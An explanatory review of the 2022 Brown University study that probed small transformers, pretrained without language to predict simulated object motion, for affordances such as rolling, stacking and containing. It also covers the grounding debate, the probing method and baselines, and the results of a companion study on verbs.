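# Learning What Objects Can Do from Simulated Physics: The 2022 Affordance Study by Merullo, Ebert, Eickhoff and Pavlick

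## The question of grounding and the work before 2022

In *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations* (2022), Merullo, Ebert and colleagues at Brown University trained small neural networks to predict how an object would move through a simulated room. They then tested whether the networks had also learned which objects can roll, slide, bounce, stack, contain something or fit in a grasping hand. The training used no words because the researchers wanted to know whether the concepts behind nouns and verbs can form without language. At the time, critics faulted language models for having no contact with the things their words describe.

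### Grounding, affordances and probes

Grounding is a connection between words, or a network's internal representations, and the non-linguistic world of perception, action and goals. A child who hears "ball" while a ball rolls past can connect the word to the object, but a program trained only on text can connect it only to other words, such as "throw", "kick" and "round".

In 1977, the psychologist James Gibson developed the theory of affordances, the actions that an object supports. A ball affords rolling and a cup affords containing. Affordances matter for language because much of knowing a noun is knowing what one can do with the thing it names, and much of knowing a verb is knowing which things can take part in the action. Gibson held that people perceive affordances directly, without internal processing. Other scholars dispute this view, and Merullo and colleagues do not endorse it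 in general, but they found it a helpful starting point for the idea that watching an object move may be enough to learn a good deal about its uses.

Self-supervised pretraining trains a network to predict part of its training data, so nobody has to label the data. For example, the network might learn to predict the word after "she poured the tea into the", or a ball's next few positions from the first seconds of its path. To make these predictions, it turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation.

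Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in a network's representations, so researchers need a way to find out what information they hold. A common tool is the probe. Researchers freeze the network, feed its representations to a very simple classifier, and train only the classifier to answer a question such as "can this object roll?" If the classifier then answers correctly for objects that were not in its training data, the representations contain that information in a form that is easy to extract. A successful probe does not show whether the network itself uses the information.

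### The dispute over text-only training

By 2020 language models such as BERT and GPT-2 were doing well on tests that seemed to require understanding. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained on text alone has no way, even in principle, to learn meaning. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. To understand is to recover i from e. Intents concern something outside language, such as the window that a speaker wants opened. A further relation C pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part that stays constant from one use to the next. Conventional meaning also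 needs an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. A language model's training data contain the expressions but neither the intents nor the conventional meanings, so Bender and Koller conclude that the data carry too little signal to learn M or C.

In a thought experiment that illustrates this point, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts in and poses as one of the speakers. It handles small talk easily. But when the other speaker sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can offer only stock praise, because it has never connected words like "rope" and "coconut" with actual objects. It also can't help her when she needs a weapon against a bear.

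Bender and Koller also consider a case closer to the 2022 study, in which a system trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two. They argue that the system still could not answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Merullo and colleagues gave their networks only the non-linguistic half of such a training set, so their experiment could not by itself refute this argument.

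Bender and Koller grant that language models learn a useful reflection of meaning, and that a learner might acquire meaning from text plus grounding data, to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. They argue that more text would not help, because people constantly form new intents about a changing world. They also note that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that toddlers pick up new words when they and another person are attending to the same thing.

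The conclusion follows fairly directly from the definitions, so the disagreement is over the definitions themselves, especially whether meaning has to involve communicative intent. Pavlick (2023) later disputed this requirement in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*. Whether giving a model some contact with the world would measurably improve what it learns was also an empirical question that no definition could settle.

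### What "roll" entails

Linguists already had fairly precise proposals about what a word's meaning might correspond to in the world. These came from lexical semantics, the study of what individual words mean and what follows from using them truthfully. For example, "roll" entails rotation, because if a ball rolled, it must have turned.

Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2016), in *Generating Simulations of Motion Events from Verbal Descriptions*, a paper first published in 2014, wrote such entailments down for verbs of motion. When a ball slides, its location changes, it stays in contact with the floor, and its orientation remains the same. When it rolls, the orientation changes as well. When it bounces, contact with the floor switches off and on. Their formal version of "roll" combines a loop for location with a loop for rotation. Slightly simplified, the location loop is:

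(y := w; y ≠ w; d(b, y) < d(b, w))⁺

Here b is the ball's starting place, y is its current place, w is its next place, d is distance, and the plus sign means one or more repetitions. The ball keeps moving to a new place that is farther from the start than the last. The other loop does the same for the angle of rotation. Without that loop, the rest is close to "slide".

Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy turned these definitions into animations with Unity, the game engine that Merullo and colleagues later used. In these animations, a faulty definition produces a movement that looks wrong. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy hypothesized that any two motion verbs differ in at least one feature of physical motion, though they acknowledged that this may be too strong.

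Merullo and colleagues also cite Siskind (2011) for the analysis of "roll" as a set of changes in position and rotation. That paper, *Grounding the Lexical Semantics of Verbs in Visual Perception*, first appeared in 2001 and describes LEONARD, a system that recognized seven events in real video of a hand moving colored blocks: pick up, put down, stack, unstack, move, assemble and disassemble. The citation is loose, because "roll" is not among these events and their definitions rest on support, contact and attachment. For example, a hand picks up a block when the block stops resting on something else and the hand starts supporting it.

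Siskind argued against defining events by their motion profile, meaning the positions, velocities and accelerations of the objects. The speed and angle of a hand's approach are irrelevant to whether it picks something up. In a preliminary test on 35 short films, LEONARD missed six events and reported none that had not happened. Siskind's view differs from others in the tradition, and the difference matters for the 2022 study, whose networks received data on only one object at a time. Rolling and sliding show up in an object's path, but stacking and containing are relations between objects.

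### From predicting text to predicting events

In both of these systems, a person wrote the definitions by hand. Merullo and colleagues hoped that a network might learn something similar without help, because language models learn syntax without being taught grammar. A network that has to continue "the keys to the cabinet" will do better if it tracks that the subject is plural. Researchers had found that models trained only to predict text encode subject-verb agreement and information close to a sentence's parse tree. Bender and Koller accept these findings, which concern form.

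The 2022 study's guiding analogy extends this idea to the physical world. Predicting sequences of text taught networks syntactic structure, so predicting sequences of events might teach them semantic structure. A network that must predict where a thrown bottle will be a moment later should do better if it represents, in some way, that the bottle can roll.

The analogy is imperfect because grammar directly affects the sequence a language model predicts, whereas a cup's ability to hold water doesn't directly affect how the empty cup tumbles across a floor. Merullo and colleagues bet that shape affects both, so a network that has to predict how the cup tumbles would also encode much of what determines whether it can hold water.

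### Earlier attempts to connect words and scenes

Two of the same researchers, Ebert and Pavlick, had first tried a more direct approach, recording speech and scene together. For *A Visuospatial Dataset for Naturalistic Verb Learning* (2020), they put 18 people in a virtual-reality kitchen. Each person carried out six tasks, such as setting the table or washing dishes, and talked through them as a parent might to a young child. The dataset contains 152 minutes of recordings and about 18,000 words, along with the position, rotation and velocity of every object 90 times a second.

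Ebert and Pavlick expected models to learn verbs better from 3D objects than from pixels, since infants divide the world into objects long before they understand language. They chose 14 verbs that children learn early and, for each use of a verb, took the five seconds of activity that followed it. They summarized these clips either with hand-designed features of the path of the object that moved most or with features from a network pretrained to recognize images. In some versions, they also used the spoken verbs to guide how they compressed the features. They then tested whether the models could name the action in 189 clips from two people held out of the training.

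Neither approach worked well. Random guessing scored 32% when an answer counted as correct if at least one of two annotators accepted it. The two best models, one using image features without verb guidance and the other using 3D features with it, each scored 40%. With so few clips, that difference from chance was not significant. The model using 3D features without verb guidance scored 20%, clearly worse than guessing.

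Much of the difficulty came from the speech. When Ebert and Pavlick checked a sample of clips, the clip showed what the word named about 80% of the time for nouns and 40% for verbs, and never for "eat" or "go". People talk about actions before, after and instead of doing them, and the researchers saw their result as consistent with evidence that children also find verbs hard to learn from co-occurrence alone. The 3D models did better on "pick", "take" and "hold", while the image model did better on "wash", presumably because a sink fills much of the view. The 3D features were designed by hand, so the score of 20% is weak evidence about what a trained network could learn from the same kind of recording. The 2022 study again used 3D recordings, but without speech.

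A second line of work started from language models and added vision. *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* (Yun, Sun and Pavlick, 2021) examined VideoBERT, which learned from the speech and images of roughly 300,000 cooking videos, and VisualBERT, which learned from captioned photographs. Yun, Sun and Pavlick also trained a version of each model with the same architecture and text but no images. They compared each model with its text-only version on tasks that involve only text, so that any advantage would have to come from better representations of language.

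One task was to choose the more sensible way to reach a physical goal, such as taking the gloss off furniture with steel wool or a cotton ball. With the strongest of three probes, vision raised accuracy from 62.4% to 63.7% for the video model and from 58.6% to 61.7% for the photograph model, where guessing gives 50%. On tests of sentence meaning, such as who does what to whom, the model with vision scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, but by only about half a point. Yun and colleagues also checked whether the representation of "knife" differs when the knife is sharp. Probes recovered the adjective 98% to 99% of the time with or without vision, so images could add almost nothing.

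Yun and colleagues concluded that the gains were too small to show a benefit. They did not conclude that grounding is unimportant, and their study's design would not have supported that conclusion. The video model was trained mostly on cooking videos, while the tests used text on a much broader range of topics, and there may be better ways of combining images with words. Pavlick later called the null result "unsatisfying".

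### Learning the physics first

The most encouraging precedent was *PIGLeT* (2021), in which Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the order by teaching a network what actions do to objects before connecting it to language. Their data came from THOR, a simulated house in which an agent can slice an apple, fill a cup or throw a vase. They trained the network on 280,000 changes of state. Given the objects and an action, it had to predict what the objects would be like afterwards. They then joined it to a language model with just 500 examples described in English.

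At test time the system received the state of the objects and a sentence such as "The robot throws the vase", and predicted each object's attributes. It got every attribute right for 81.1% of objects. T5-11B, a text model about a hundred times larger, reached 64.2% after training on the same English examples. The gap was wider for kinds of object missing from those examples, where the system scored 80.2% and T5-11B scored 59.1%.

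The comparison with T5 is not quite fair, because T5 was not trained on the 280,000 interactions. In a cleaner test, removing that stage from PIGLeT itself cut accuracy on the validation set from 81.8% to 10.4%. Zellers and colleagues also tried a language model trained on text that never used the word "mug". The combined system still predicted, with 80% accuracy, what would happen to mugs. Physical knowledge learned without language could evidently support the use of words later.

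However, the physical knowledge came in predefined categories. THOR describes each object by 42 named attributes, including whether it is broken and whether it is hot, cold or at room temperature. The network had to learn how these attributes change, but it didn't have to discover categories such as breaking or heating. Merullo and colleagues identify this reliance on symbols as the difference from their own approach, in which the network would receive unlabeled motion and have to form any categories itself.

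## How the 2022 experiment worked

To get unlabeled motion, Merullo and colleagues built SPATIAL, a dataset of single objects moving through an empty room in Unity. Its 39 objects, one of them a soccer ball, fall into 11 categories. At the start of a recording, the simulator gives the ball one random push or throw. After that, only the simulated physics affects it. The recording lasts up to 4 seconds at 60 frames a second, for a maximum of 240 frames.

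Each frame describes the ball by nine points in space, consisting of the eight corners of a box drawn around it and the center. Every point has three coordinates, so a frame is a list of 27 numbers and a full recording has 6,480. The box turns with the ball, so the numbers capture rotation as well as position. They leave out color, texture and the shape of the surface inside the box. A soccer ball and a cube of the same width have identical boxes and differ only once they move, when the ball keeps rolling along the floor and the cube settles on one of its faces. Some other objects have distinctive boxes even before they move, such as a book, whose box is wide and flat.

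The paper's introduction gives the dataset's size as 9.5K sequences, but the more detailed counts are more reliable: 2,376 sequences for training and 9,283 for evaluation. At 4 seconds each, the training sequences would total less than two hours and 40 minutes of motion.

Every object also has six yes-or-no labels, for rolling, sliding, stacking, containing, grasping and bouncing. The researchers took these affordances partly from *PROST*, a test for language models by Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues (2021). It has 18,736 multiple-choice questions, such as which of four objects is the easiest to roll. Some of the concepts changed in SPATIAL. In PROST, sliding and bouncing are properties of surfaces, so ice is good for sliding and asphalt for bouncing, whereas in SPATIAL they are properties of the moving object. PROST also contrasts graspable things such as bottles with flour and snow,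 while grasping in SPATIAL depends on whether a hand fits around the object.

Such labels involve some judgment. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked nine people to check which things had which affordance, agreement was 94.6%, even though the researchers had chosen simple examples.

### Predicting the next quarter of a second

The main network receives part of the ball's path and predicts the next 8 to 16 frames, or 0.13 to 0.27 seconds of motion. It is a transformer, like BERT and GPT-2, but a tiny one, with one encoder layer, one decoder layer and one attention head. The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. The encoder turns the observed frames into a representation, which the decoder turns into predicted coordinates. The attention head computes how much weight each frame should give to the others, which lets the network combine, for example,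 the ball's present position with its position a few frames earlier.

Training reduces the mean squared error between the predicted and the actual coordinates. For a prediction of T frames, this is:

MSE = (1 / 27T) Σₜ Σⱼ (x̂ₜⱼ − xₜⱼ)²

Here t indexes the predicted frames, j indexes the 27 numbers in a frame, x is the actual value and x̂ is the predicted one. The error is the average squared difference between the actual and predicted coordinates. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so a coordinate that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, while one that is off by 0.2 adds 0.04. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

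This formula has no term for rolling or any other affordance, so Merullo and colleagues describe whatever the network learns about affordances as coming "for free".

While a ball and a mug are in the air, their centers follow the same kind of curve, and a network could predict a quarter of a second of flight quite well from speed and gravity alone. Shape matters much more when the object hits the floor and bounces, tips over, slides or rolls away, so most of what the network could learn about affordances probably came from these moments of contact.

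### The four models

The researchers compared four models:

| Model | What it receives | What it learns to do | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Blind | 3D coordinates | Predict the next coordinates | Whether motion alone is enough |
| No-Training | 3D coordinates | Nothing; its weights stay random | Against 3D Blind: what pretraining adds |
| 3D Visual-Spatial | 3D coordinates and still images of the object | Predict the next coordinates and judge whether the images match | Against 3D Blind: what images and the matching task add |
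| 2D Visual | Video frames and the object's outline box in each frame | Predict the next boxes | Against the 3D models: what 3D data adds |

The other results are hard to interpret without the No-Training model. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low. The answer depends on the comparison, and several studies have found that probes can extract a good deal from networks with random weights. A random network transforms its input but does not necessarily destroy the information in it. In SPATIAL, the input already includes the object's proportions and rotation, so a probe might identify many rolling objects before the network has learned anything. Only the amount by which the 3D Blind model outperforms the No-Training model can be credited to pretraining.

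For the 2D Visual model, the researchers used RPIN, a system from Qi, Wang and colleagues' *Learning Long-term Visual Dynamics with Region Proposal Interaction Networks* (2020). It takes several video frames along with a rectangle marking each object. The network processes the whole image before extracting the features inside each rectangle, so those features also carry some information about the surroundings. It is trained to predict from them where the rectangles will be in later frames, again by minimizing squared error. Merullo and colleagues adapted RPIN's simulated billiards settings, in which the network receives four frames, enough to infer how fast the balls are moving, and predicts only the rectangles.

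RPIN was a strong system for predicting motion in video, which makes it a serious competitor. It also differs from the 3D models in more than the kind of data it receives. Qi and colleagues designed it for scenes with several objects, and it updates each object's features using a term for the object itself plus a sum over all the others:

e(i) = A( O(x(i)) + Σ R(x(i), x(j)) ), summed over every j other than i

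Here x(i) stands for the features of object i, and A, O and R are small networks that RPIN learns. With a single object in the room, there is no j to sum over, so the part that models collisions between objects contributes nothing.

The prediction targets differ too. RPIN predicts four numbers per frame, for the center and size of an upright rectangle. The rectangle around a ball looks the same whether the ball is rolling or sliding, so RPIN can predict it without tracking rotation. The 3D models are penalized if they get the rotation wrong, because the corners of their box end up in the wrong places. If the 3D models do better, the reason could be the 3D input, the richer target or the architecture, and this comparison can't separate them.

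### The image-matching task

The 3D Visual-Spatial model receives the same coordinates as the 3D Blind model, plus still images of an object. It also has to predict whether the images show the object that is moving. They do half of the time, and otherwise the researchers swap in images of an object with different affordances. For instance, they might pair the path of the soccer ball with pictures of a book, but not with pictures of another ball that has the same six labels.

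The task encourages the network to connect how objects look with how they move. It might not learn this connection otherwise, because the coordinates alone are already a good guide to where the object is going. A photograph can also show details that a box can't, such as the opening of a cup.

However, choosing the swaps this way requires the affordance labels. The network doesn't receive the labels, only whether each pair matched. But every mismatched pair in its training differs in affordances, so training rewards it for detecting the same differences that the probes later test, and never requires it to distinguish two objects with the same affordances. This weakens the claim that the representations form without explicit supervision. Choosing the swapped object at random would have avoided the problem.

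The 3D Blind model has no matching task and trains without the labels, so it is the better evidence on whether affordances can emerge from prediction alone. If the 3D Visual-Spatial model scores higher, the difference may come partly from the images and partly from the labels used for the swaps.

### From the trained network to the probe

After training, Merullo and colleagues froze the weights and trained a separate linear probe for each affordance. The probe for rolling takes the network's representation of a recording, h, and computes

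score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where the h's are the numbers in the representation and the probe learns the w's and b. A score above zero means that the object can roll. The probe can weigh the numbers differently, but it can't combine them in more complicated ways, so any hard work has to have happened in the network.

Keeping the probe this simple helps because a powerful probe can memorize its training examples and score well whatever the representation contains. Belinkov describes a check for memorization in which researchers shuffle the labels, so that a probe can succeed only by memorizing them. Linear probes tend to do much better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, while more complex probes often show a smaller gap.

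Testing the probe on new objects also guards against memorization. The soccer ball is one of the training objects, but another ball, called BuckyBall, is not. A probe that had only memorized how the network represents the soccer ball would have no basis for classifying BuckyBall. If the probe predicts that BuckyBall can roll, the network must represent the two balls similarly in some relevant way. This is still a fairly easy test, because BuckyBall is a new object of a familiar kind. A network that grouped objects into categories such as balls and books could pass it without representing rolling as something that balls and cans share.

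The researchers also balanced the test sets so that half of the examples for each affordance have the label "yes". Guessing therefore gives 50% accuracy. Without this balancing, a probe that always answered "yes" would score well on any affordance that most of the objects have.

### Affordances that never occur in the recordings

The recordings given to the networks directly show objects rolling, sliding and bouncing, which are three of the six affordances. They never show the other three, stacking, containing and grasping, because each recording has only one object and no hand.

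Merullo and colleagues still expected an object's shape to leave traces of its affordances in its motion. The flat faces that make a block stable in a stack also bring it to rest on one side after a tumble. A body narrow enough for a hand to close around turns differently about its long axis than end over end. Containing is a harder case because the box around a cup doesn't show that the cup is hollow. For the 3D Blind model, any sign of this would have to come from the cup's proportions or from the way it wobbles and rolls.

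A probe could also do well on stacking just by detecting whether an object can roll, since things that roll are often hard to stack. In PROST's word lists, balls, bottles and eggs can roll and are hard to stack, while books, blocks and boxes can be stacked and don't roll. No item in those lists is both stackable and rollable. If the objects in SPATIAL are similar, a good score on stacking would partly measure how well the probe detects rolling.

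Belinkov also cites experiments in which probes recovered a linguistic property from models trained on data where that property was useless for the task. A network could likewise learn information about containing that doesn't help its predictions.

### Watching without acting or reading

The network learns only from recordings of simulated events, although the word "interactions" in the study's title can suggest that it handles objects and learns from the consequences. The simulator sets each push at random, and the network cannot make a throw harder or turn a cup over. Children, by contrast, "grab, push, and play with the objects around them" before they can talk, as Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues note. The recorded events are also simple. Each one in SPATIAL consists of a single push or throw with no agent, whereas the same laboratory's companion study of verbs, *Do Trajectories Encode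 Verb Meaning?* by Ebert, Sun and Pavlick (2022), used simulated recordings in which an agent interacts with the objects.

The networks receive no text either, not even the objects' names. English words appear only in the labels, which the researchers use to train and score the probes and, for the 3D Visual-Spatial model, to choose the swapped images. A successful probe for rolling would mean that people can find their own concept of rolling in the representations of a network that has no word for it.

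The published paper has no text-only baseline. It might have been fairly easy to add one, for example by giving a language model the names of the same objects and probing its representations for the same six affordances. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had found that language models of the time were poor at questions about such affordances, and that more parameters and training data helped only a little. But their scores can't be compared with probe scores, because their models had to choose answers without further training, while a probe learns from labeled examples. The 2022 experiment can therefore show whether watching objects move is enough to learn something about affordances, but not whether it teaches more than reading about them.

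## What the 2022 experiment found

Every model, including the one with random weights, beat guessing on all six affordances. The table gives the accuracies Merullo and colleagues report, in percent, where guessing gives 50. The bottom row and the last column are calculated from their figures. The last column is the 3D Blind score minus the No-Training score, which is the gain from pretraining on motion.

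| Affordance | Examples | 3D Visual-Spatial | 3D Blind | No-Training | 2D Visual | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | 1,715 | 63.7 | 59.2 | 61.2 | 59.6 | −2.0 |
| Roll | 1,258 | 69.0 | 66.5 | 66.3 | 56.0 | +0.2 |
| Stack | 1,307 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 63.4 | 58.0 | +1.3 |
| Contain | 1,510 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 59.3 | 58.2 | +7.2 |
| Grasp | 1,652 | 66.3 | 67.2 | 63.4 | 62.9 | +3.8 |
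| Bounce | 276 | 79.7 | 82.6 | 76.0 | 73.9 | +6.6 |
| Mean | | 68.3 | 67.8 | 64.9 | 61.4 | +2.9 |

These scores are modest. Except for bouncing, the best model for each affordance is right about two-thirds of the time. Images improved the scores for sliding, rolling and stacking but lowered them for the other three affordances. The average gain was half a point, even though the image-matching task indirectly used the affordance labels.

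The paper's summary of these numbers is slightly inaccurate. In the table, the full 3D model's lead over the 2D Visual model ranges from 3.4 points for grasping to 13.0 for rolling, but Merullo and colleagues give the range as 4 to 11 in the text. They also write that pretraining on interactions beats the video model in every category, which is true of the 3D Visual-Spatial model but not of the 3D Blind model, which scores just below the video model on sliding.

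### What pretraining adds

Merullo and colleagues had expected the No-Training model to do much worse than the others, but on average it came within about 2.9 points of the 3D Blind model. The average gap was 2.7 points on F1, a score that combines how many of the true cases a probe finds with how often its "yes" answers are right.

Pretraining added most for containing, which never happens in the recordings. It added almost nothing for rolling and took two points away for sliding, the two affordances most visible in them. These results are also unexpected, because the study's guiding idea was that a network has to represent rolling to predict where a soccer ball will go next.

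The result for containing is probably the best evidence in the table that a network learns something about unobserved affordances from prediction. It rests on 1,510 examples, and the untrained network scored only 59.3%. But the trained network may simply have grouped familiar kinds of object, such as bowls, by how they tumble, without representing anything about hollowness. That could be enough for the probe, since Merullo and colleagues note that some test objects look like objects in the training set and differ in size and mass.

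The results for stacking are similar to those for rolling, with a high score before training and little gain from it. This could be because the stacking probe mostly detects objects that don't roll. Of the 39 objects, 23 can roll and 17 can be stacked, so at least one can do both, but every other object might do exactly one.

### Why an untrained network scores so well

Much of the answer lies in the input. Merullo and colleagues plot the height of a thrown object's center and of one corner of its box. Once the object reaches the floor, the center stays fairly level whether it rolls or slides. The corner stays level only if the object slides. For a ball of radius r rolling straight ahead, with its box turning about an axis parallel to one edge, the height of a corner is:

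height = r + √2 · r · sin(d/r + φ)

Here d is the distance rolled and φ is the corner's starting angle. Over full turns, each corner's average height is r, the same as the center's. If the box slides flat instead, four corners stay at height 0 and four at 2r. The researchers gave the probes an average of the encoder's outputs over the observed frames, and a difference this large can easily remain after a random transformation and averaging. The 3D coordinates therefore already provided much of the information the probes needed to detect rolling.

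More generally, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of a random network's input if the network has enough outputs. In one simulation, they encoded two hidden quantities in 256 numbers and passed these through an untrained network. A linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. The transformer in the affordance study is also 100 units wide, although its input is far messier than two hidden quantities.

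Kutluozen and colleagues found that trained and untrained networks differ more clearly when the test is reversed, using the quantities to predict the representation. At a width of 1,024, the two quantities accounted for about 20% of the variation in the random network's representation. In a network trained to report them, with a penalty on large weights, they accounted for 99%. A linear probe can find a property in either network, even though the property dominates the representation only in the trained one.

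Merullo and colleagues mapped the models' representations with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together in a two-dimensional plot. Objects that roll and objects that slide form distinct clusters in the 3D Blind model's map but not in the No-Training model's, although the two models' probe scores for rolling are almost identical. Pretraining may therefore have made the distinction more prominent without making it easier for a probe to extract.

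This is weak evidence, since t-SNE maps depend heavily on their settings. The 3D Visual-Spatial model also lacks the clusters, even though it has the best probe scores for both rolling and sliding. Merullo and colleagues suggest that visual information may compete with the 3D information in that model. Testing in the opposite direction, from affordances to representations, would be a more direct check.

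### The lead over the video model

The No-Training model beat the 2D Visual model on every affordance, by 3.5 points on average and by 10.3 on rolling. So more than half of the 3D Blind model's 6.4-point average lead over the 2D Visual model existed before any training. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute most of the gains to the 3D input.

The comparison can't establish that, because RPIN also has a different architecture, a simpler prediction target and less of each recording as input. The transformer receives almost everything up to the frames it has to predict, while RPIN receives four frames, which cover only a small part of a ball's path and may come from before it lands.

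Poor training is a less likely explanation. RPIN's prediction error on the Unity videos was 20.98. On simulated billiards, it was 25.77 in its developers' published results and 15.53 when Merullo and colleagues repeated the experiment. Errors on different videos aren't strictly comparable, but these at least suggest that the network had learned to follow the objects.

The 2022 finding that 3D beats 2D is better read as one complete system beating another, since the networks differed as well as the inputs. A fairer test would keep the network the same and change only the input, as *Comparing Trajectory and Vision Modalities for Verb Representation* (Ebert, Sun and Pavlick, 2023) later did for verbs.

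### How firm the numbers are

The table has no error bars. If each test clip were an independent sample, the 95% margin of error would be plus or minus 2 to 3 points for most scores and about 5 for bouncing. Between the 3D Blind and No-Training scores, the gains for containing and grasping would then be statistically significant, the gain for bouncing would fall just short of significance, and the other three differences could easily be due to chance.

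The clips aren't independent, because many show the same object. Only seven of the 39 objects have the bounce label, and three of those, all balls, are in the test set. Half of the 276 bounce examples are positive, so each ball would supply about 46 if the clips are evenly spread. A probe that misclassified every clip of one ball would then lose 17 points, while the 6.6-point gain from pretraining amounts to about 18 clips. Only eight objects in the dataset have the contain label, so the gain there could also depend on a few bowls or mugs. Repeating the experiment with different objects held out would show how much the scores depend on this choice.

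The random baseline's score depends on which random weights are used. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks for brain recordings, the scores of two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average, and by as much as 0.115, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those networks and tasks are very different, but 0.030 is about the size of the average gain from pretraining in the affordance study. The affordance study's table gives only one No-Training score per affordance, so it doesn't show how much that baseline varies.

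Another problem is that the labels describe objects, while each clip shows an event. If BuckyBall hits something and stops immediately, the correct answer is still that it can roll. This limits how accurate any network could be from motion alone.

Merullo and colleagues use this point to explain the weak result for sliding. A cardboard box usually slides, but it sometimes tumbles over, and then the clip looks more like rolling. They argue that stacking and containing are less affected, because the way a box tumbles still shows that it has sharp edges and can therefore be stacked.

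The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A tumbling box should cause errors in the rolling probe too, yet all three networks that received 3D coordinates scored higher on rolling than on stacking. At least six of the 39 objects are labeled as both rolling and sliding, so even a perfect distinction between the two motions would not show which objects can slide. Ambiguous labels also affect all four models equally, so they can't by themselves explain the drop from 61.2% to 59.2% after pretraining, which may be noise.

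### Changing one physical parameter at a time

A probe might correctly classify an object as one that rolls, but only because the object's bounding box is a cube or because the object travels far. Merullo and colleagues therefore tested whether their models responded to rotation, which the verb "roll" entails.

Merullo and his colleagues started with ten recordings, five of BuckyBall rolling and five of a cardboard box sliding. For each one, they generated 20 new versions, changing a single simulation parameter each time, and used the probe for sliding to classify them as rolling or sliding. The parameters were mass, the force of the throw, the starting position along each of two axes, the object's shape, and rotation. For example, they moved the starting point by one or two meters, or changed the mass from 1.14 units to as little as 0.94 or as much as 1.34.

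The researchers changed how two objects rotated. They locked BuckyBall's rotation, so the ball skidded across the floor without turning. They replaced the cardboard box's collider, the invisible shape that the physics engine uses to work out contact, with a sphere, so the box rolled like a ball.

Changing rotation had the largest effect. In the researchers' examples, the locked ball's classification changed from rolling to sliding, and that of the box with the spherical collider changed from sliding to rolling. The box kept its shape, so the result can't come from its proportions alone. This agrees with the linguistic analysis the study drew on, in which rotation separates "roll" from "slide".

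The distance an object rolled also affected the results, even though distance isn't part of what "roll" means. When a heavier ball or a weaker throw led to a shorter roll, the probe scored the 3D Blind model's representation as less like rolling, usually without changing the final answer. Replacing BuckyBall with a ball shaped like a cartoon bomb had a similar effect because the bomb got stuck on its cap after one turn. In the training data, rolling objects tend to travel farther than sliding ones, so distance is a useful clue.

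The changes were also very unequal in size. Removing all rotation greatly changes the 27 numbers in each frame, while altering the mass by at most 18% may barely affect them. Any network that passes its input along would probably respond much more to the first change than to the second. The researchers ran the analysis on their trained models, so it can't show whether the No-Training model would have responded the same way, though its score on rolling suggests it might have.

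The test also provides more evidence about verbs than about affordances. Locking the rotation changes what the ball does in that recording, so a probe that switches its answer is detecting whether the ball is rolling now. An affordance is supposed to be something the ball has even while it sits still.

### The companion study of verbs

The best answer to the worry that pretraining adds little is in *Do Trajectories Encode Verb Meaning?*, which Ebert and colleagues published the same month. They also trained a network to predict motion without any words, but they tested it on what happens in a clip, not on what an object can do.

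In the 2022 study, a simulated agent picks up, puts down, pushes, hits and throws an object in a room with a counter. It chooses its actions at random, depending on whether the object is in its hand, on the counter or on the ground. Every three minutes the simulator draws a new shape (a cube, sphere, capsule or cylinder) and new values for properties such as mass, friction and bounciness. Each frame consists of ten numbers: three for the object's position, three for the hand's position and four for the object's rotation. The network never receives the object's shape, so it can't recognize a ball by its proportions.

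Ebert and colleagues say the pretraining data consists of 400,000 three-minute sessions, which would total 20,000 hours, but in their 2023 paper they give 3,000 hours for the same dataset. By either figure, it is more than a thousand times as large as the affordance study's training set.

To label the data, the researchers cut 1.5-second clips and asked crowdworkers questions such as "Does the object bounce?" For each of 24 verbs, five workers judged each of 100 clips, and the researchers used the majority answer. The workers agreed most about verbs involving gravity, such as "fall", and least about some rotation verbs, such as "turn" and "spin". They did distinguish rolling from sliding, since only half of the clips labeled as rolls were also labeled as slides.

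The score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a model ranks clips where a verb applies above clips where it doesn't.

| Method | mAP |
|---|---|
| Random answers in proportion to the labels | 41.4 |
| Linear classifier on the raw trajectories | 65.3 |
| Network trained only on the labeled clips | 72.2 |
| Pretrained network, frozen, with a linear probe | 76.3 |
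| Pretrained network, trained further on the labels | 77.4 |

Pretraining raised the score by 11.0 points over the raw trajectories. The pretrained network also scored 4.1 points higher than the network trained directly on the labels, and training the pretrained network further on the labels added only 1.1 points. Almost everything this network could use to tell the verbs apart was therefore available once it had learned to predict motion.

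The gains varied by verb. "Fall", "fall off", "fall over" and "pick up" did well even with the raw trajectories, presumably because a change in height is enough to identify them. Pretraining helped most with "slide", "roll", "throw", "toss", "put down", "turn", "flip" and "stop". Ebert and colleagues point out that many of these verbs depend on the manner of motion, especially on how an object rotates. A linear classifier is badly suited to detecting rotation because left and right turns push its weighted sum in opposite directions. But some rotation verbs, including "spin", "tip" and "topple", gained little, as did "bounce" and "drop".

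This is nearly the reverse of the affordance results, where pretraining helped with bouncing but not with rolling or sliding. The labels may explain part of the difference. "Bounce" applies only to a few particular balls in the affordance study, so a network can do well by recognizing them, whereas the same sphere in the verb study may bounce in one clip and land without bouncing in the next. The input probably matters too, because the corners of a box make rotation obvious from the start, while four abstract rotation numbers leave more to learn in pretraining. A network with a thousand times more data also has more opportunity to learn.

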